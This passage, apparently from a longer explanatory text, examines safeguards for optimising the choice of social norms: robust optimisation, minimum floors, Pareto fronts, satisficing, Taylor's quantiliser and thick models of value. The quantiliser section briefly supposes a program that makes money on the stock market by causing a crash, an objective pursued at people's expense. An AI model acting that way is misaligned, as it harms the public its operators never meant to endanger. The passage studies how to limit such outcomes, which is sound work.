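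The number of alternatives is a problem too. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, note that participants in an earlier study found a large set hard to interpret, and that varied designs don't necessarily differ in ways people care about. For a German university's energy supply, they first interviewed eleven stakeholders about their objectives and used these to guide the search. They then ranked the resulting 691 alternatives by each stakeholder's preferences. Ranking makes the list manageable but brings back scores and weights, with their faults.

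### Protecting the answer against small errors

*Robust optimisation* looks for an answer that stays acceptable for every value of the uncertain data within a stated range. It matters most for constraints, because a corner solution usually meets several of them with no margin. The diet of beans and squash supplied exactly 18 milligrams of iron. If both foods contain 5% less iron than the tables list, the woman gets 17.1. A robust version uses the lower figure for every nutrient, which raises the cost from $2.75 to $2.89 a day.

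Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, report how small data errors affected 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. They changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by random amounts of up to 0.01%, and left alone those that looked exact. In 13 of the programs, the usual optimal answer then broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. In one program with 1,000 variables, the worst case fell short by 450%.

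When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protected the answers against errors ten times as large (0.1%), the objective never got worse by more than 1%. The loss may be greater when protecting against errors in promotion scores, which can easily be wrong by far more than 0.1%. The constraints in norm selection mostly specify which norms conflict, and contain no measurements, so the NETLIB result is most relevant to programs with a budget or a minimum standard to meet.

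The same idea can protect the objective if we score each norm at the bottom of its plausible range. Of the two norms whose scores we shrank earlier, one was poorly understood (0.8, with a standard error of 0.3) and the other was familiar (0.6, with a standard error of 0.1). Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.2 and 0.4, so the familiar norm again scores higher. Unlike shrinking, this requires only a range for each score, not an average for norms of the same kind.

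Requiring a norm's estimate to exceed a threshold also removes most of the useless norms that a solver adds by chance. With 1,000 worthless norms and a standard error of 0.2, the plain solver enacts about 500. With a threshold of 0.4, it enacts only about 23. But the threshold excludes many good norms too. A norm with a true value of 0.3 has a positive estimate 93% of the time, but an estimate above 0.4 only 31% of the time.

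*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, addresses this drawback. Many errors are unlikely to take their worst values together, so a planner can choose how many to guard against at once. Suppose a society enacts 100 norms that should cost 1 unit each, but each cost could be up to 20% higher or lower. Covering the worst case for all 100 takes a reserve of 20 units, while covering it for any 25 takes only 5. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the range, the chance that the total cost exceeds 105 units is less than 1 in 100,000.

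That calculation fails if inflation raises every cost together, or if the solver picked those norms because someone had underestimated their costs. No robust method helps with an error outside the stated range. When the forgotten minus sign turned −1 into 1, a range of 0.4 either side of the entered score wouldn't have included the correct one.

### Floors and rights

A *floor* is a constraint that sets a minimum for a value. It prevents the solver from trading something essential for many small gains elsewhere. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer that never mentioned an ambulance scored 0.70 because it met all the lesser criteria. If calling an ambulance is a constraint, that answer is ruled out whatever its score. A right can work the same way. A legislature that forbids torture removes every norm that permits it before the solver starts, so nobody has to choose a point penalty for torture.

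Floors also limit the damage from an incomplete objective. The table shows the result if the city whose program scored only safety sets a floor for privacy but still gives privacy no score.

| Floor for privacy | Safety spending | Privacy spending | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

A roughly chosen minimum of 10 units for privacy recovers almost two thirds of the lost benefit, because the first units given to privacy do the most good. The city can set this minimum without knowing the ideal split, but only if it has thought of privacy.

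In every row, the solver spends exactly the minimum. Whoever sets a floor should therefore expect to get only that amount, and should leave a margin for error, because tiny errors broke this kind of answer in the NETLIB tests. A floor on a proxy also has the proxy's faults. For example, a city that guaranteed privacy a share of the budget could meet the floor by spending the money on privacy leaflets, even if they did little to protect privacy.

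#### When floors conflict

Suppose the border authority requires at least one norm for free movement and at least one for safety. Only free crossing promotes free movement, and it conflicts with every safety duty. No set of norms can therefore meet both requirements, and the solver reports that there is no solution.

This is more useful than it sounds. A weighted sum would have settled the conflict without telling anyone that there was one. The authority now has to decide what to do, and its options are quite different:

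- It can lower one of the floors, or rank them so that the solver meets the more important one first.
- It can allow shortfalls and charge a penalty for each. The penalties then act as weights, and many small shortfalls can again outweigh a large one.
- It can look for a new norm, such as checking one traveller in fifty, that serves safety without stopping everyone.

Only the last option could satisfy both demands, and a solver working from a fixed list can't generate it. With hundreds of constraints, it may also be hard to tell which ones conflict. Solvers such as Gurobi can search for a small group of constraints that can't all be satisfied at once, so people know which ones to examine.

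Each floor takes a decision out of the scoring, so a program with enough floors has little left to optimise. If a legislature declares every value a right, probably no set of norms will satisfy them all.

### Showing the trade-offs

A decision maker can look at the available trade-offs and pick one instead of choosing weights in advance. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal options. The compromise bill that no weights could select is on the front, so a legislature that saw the front could choose it.

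*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) applied this to the simulated tax system of Montes and Sierra. It used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate tax systems and favour those that no other candidate beats on every value. One experiment used equality and fairness, and another added three values held by different wealth groups, such as the richest group's wish to hold a larger share of total wealth.

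The selected system scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, both higher than the 0.74 that Montes and Sierra got by maximising the worse score. But the published tax system appears to break the rules of the simulation. The chance of catching an evader can't exceed 50%, but the published figure is 92%. The five groups' shares of the common fund have to add up to 100%, but the published shares add up to 276%. These may be raw numbers that the program rescaled. If they aren't, the improvement could come from catching evaders more often than the rules allow and from handing out money that the fund doesn't have.

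In this experiment, simulated citizens rather than people chose from the front, by voting. Each citizen had a randomly chosen priority, which was a norm rather than a value. Under the voting rule as written, a citizen who prioritises the tax norm votes for the system with the highest tax rate on their own group, which is probably not what Riad and colleagues intended. The vote also reduces the front to one answer, so a legislature using it would lose the main benefit of displaying the front.

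Displays also get harder to read as the number of values grows. Two values fit on an ordinary graph, but with five, Riad and colleagues had to plot three at a time, and the population held up to 210 candidates. A legislature could start with a few widely spaced options and ask for more detail around the one it prefers.

A more basic problem, which Brill raised in 1979, is that the best plan may not be on the front if the model leaves something out. At the border, requiring a passport and a security check promotes safety twice, and adding a form promotes it a third time, so the set without the form is never on the front. But if nobody listed travellers' time as a value, that set could be the best. A search for near-optimal answers with a slack of 1 point would include it, while a display of the front would not. The near-optimal search therefore protects better against omitted values, and the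 front is better when people have listed the right values but can't agree on weights.

### Stopping short of the maximum

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing program would return the first set of norms whose total score reached a preset target.

Whether satisficing is any safer depends on where the search starts. If the program starts from existing law and changes one norm at a time, the first set of norms to reach the target will probably be fairly close to existing law. If it searches in some other order, the first set to reach the target may exploit a flaw in the scoring. Montes and Sierra's search was a kind of satisficing, since it stopped as soon as a tax system scored above 0.9, but it still returned the system that made tax evaders rich.

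Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* gives a firmer guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it as a response to the unintended solutions that maximising can produce when an objective leaves things out. The announcement's example is a program told to make money on the stock market but not told to avoid causing a crash.

A quantiliser starts from ordinary options, such as rule sets drafted by experienced legislators. It keeps the top-scoring fraction *q* of them and picks one of those at random. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts, equally likely at the start, and their scores follow a bell curve. The highest-scoring draft would do 1,000 units of harm, and the others would do none.

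| Method | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the disaster | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any draft at random | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Pick from the top 10% | about 1.8 | 1% | 10 |
| Pick from the top 1% | about 2.7 | 10% | 100 |
| Pick the best | about 3.2 | 100% | 1,000 |

Picking from the top 10% instead of picking the highest-scoring option gives up a little under half of the possible gain in score, but makes the disaster a hundred times less likely.

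The guarantee doesn't depend on which drafts are harmful. When the program discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, the probability of each remaining draft is divided by *q*, and the probability of the others falls to zero. No draft's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*. If harm is never negative, then

average harm = sum of (new probability × harm) ≤ sum of (old probability / *q* × harm) = old average harm / *q*

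With *q* = 10%, the average harm is at most ten times that of an ordinary draft, however badly the objective is written. A similar limit applies to best-of-*n* sampling with a learned reward. An answer can be chosen only if the model generates it, so its chance of being chosen is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single sample.

The guarantee is weak unless disasters are rare in the starting collection. If 5% of ordinary drafts were disastrous, picking at random from the top 10% could produce a disaster half the time. Random combinations of candidate norms would be a poor starting collection, since nobody has reason to think they are usually harmless. A quantiliser also can't return anything outside the collection, so using one means losing the solver's ability to find good combinations that no legislator has thought of. A society that enacts one set of laws for a generation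 may not accept choosing them by lottery, even among good drafts.

### Should some values have no score?

All these safeguards assume that people can put their values into a form a program can use. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual forms lose too much. Its criticism covers both utility functions, which give outcomes numbers, and preference orderings, which only rank them, so it applies to the 2020 method without promotion scores as well as to weighted sums.

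One of their objections is that a ranking doesn't show where a preference came from. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure. Another objection is that a ranking contains no reasons. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity. The two groups could debate those reasons and perhaps change their minds, but a program that has only their rankings can treat the disagreement only as a difference in taste.

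Edelman and colleagues also object that preferences reduce shared practices to private benefits. People may bow in greeting because that is how their community shows respect, not because they personally benefit from it.

One proposed alternative is *thick models of value*, which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what would count as an improvement. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. If two values conflict, people can look for a third that explains when each should come first. For example, respect for the listener may settle a conflict between honesty and tact.

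Norm selection does lose information this way. A civility score of 0.4 doesn't record whether the scorer was thinking of tidy streets or of consideration for neighbours. In the Albanian survey data, a thick model might have shown that people who don't consider religion important aren't necessarily permissive. But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and they haven't shown that it can choose among hundreds of conflicting norms.

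A common reply to such objections is that people make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. RAND's analysts left the lives of bomber crews out of their formula, which had the same effect as valuing them at zero. The 2020 border method requires no numbers, but Serramia and colleagues reproduced its answers with a weighted sum. A committee that votes for free crossing over three duties has also made a trade-off, and anyone can ask what it gave up.

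The reply is right that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the trade-off. That is a good reason to show what each option gives up, but this doesn't require adding everything into one total. Hitch and McKean's advice to report the number of crews lost beside the number of targets destroyed would show the trade-off without putting a price on a life.

The reply also doesn't answer the complaint about missing reasons. Readers can't tell from the weights of 7 for free crossing and 1 for each duty why free movement matters, and the weights would change if someone proposed another norm for safety. Scorers could write a sentence explaining each number, so that critics could dispute the reason as well as the score, though the solver would still use only the number.
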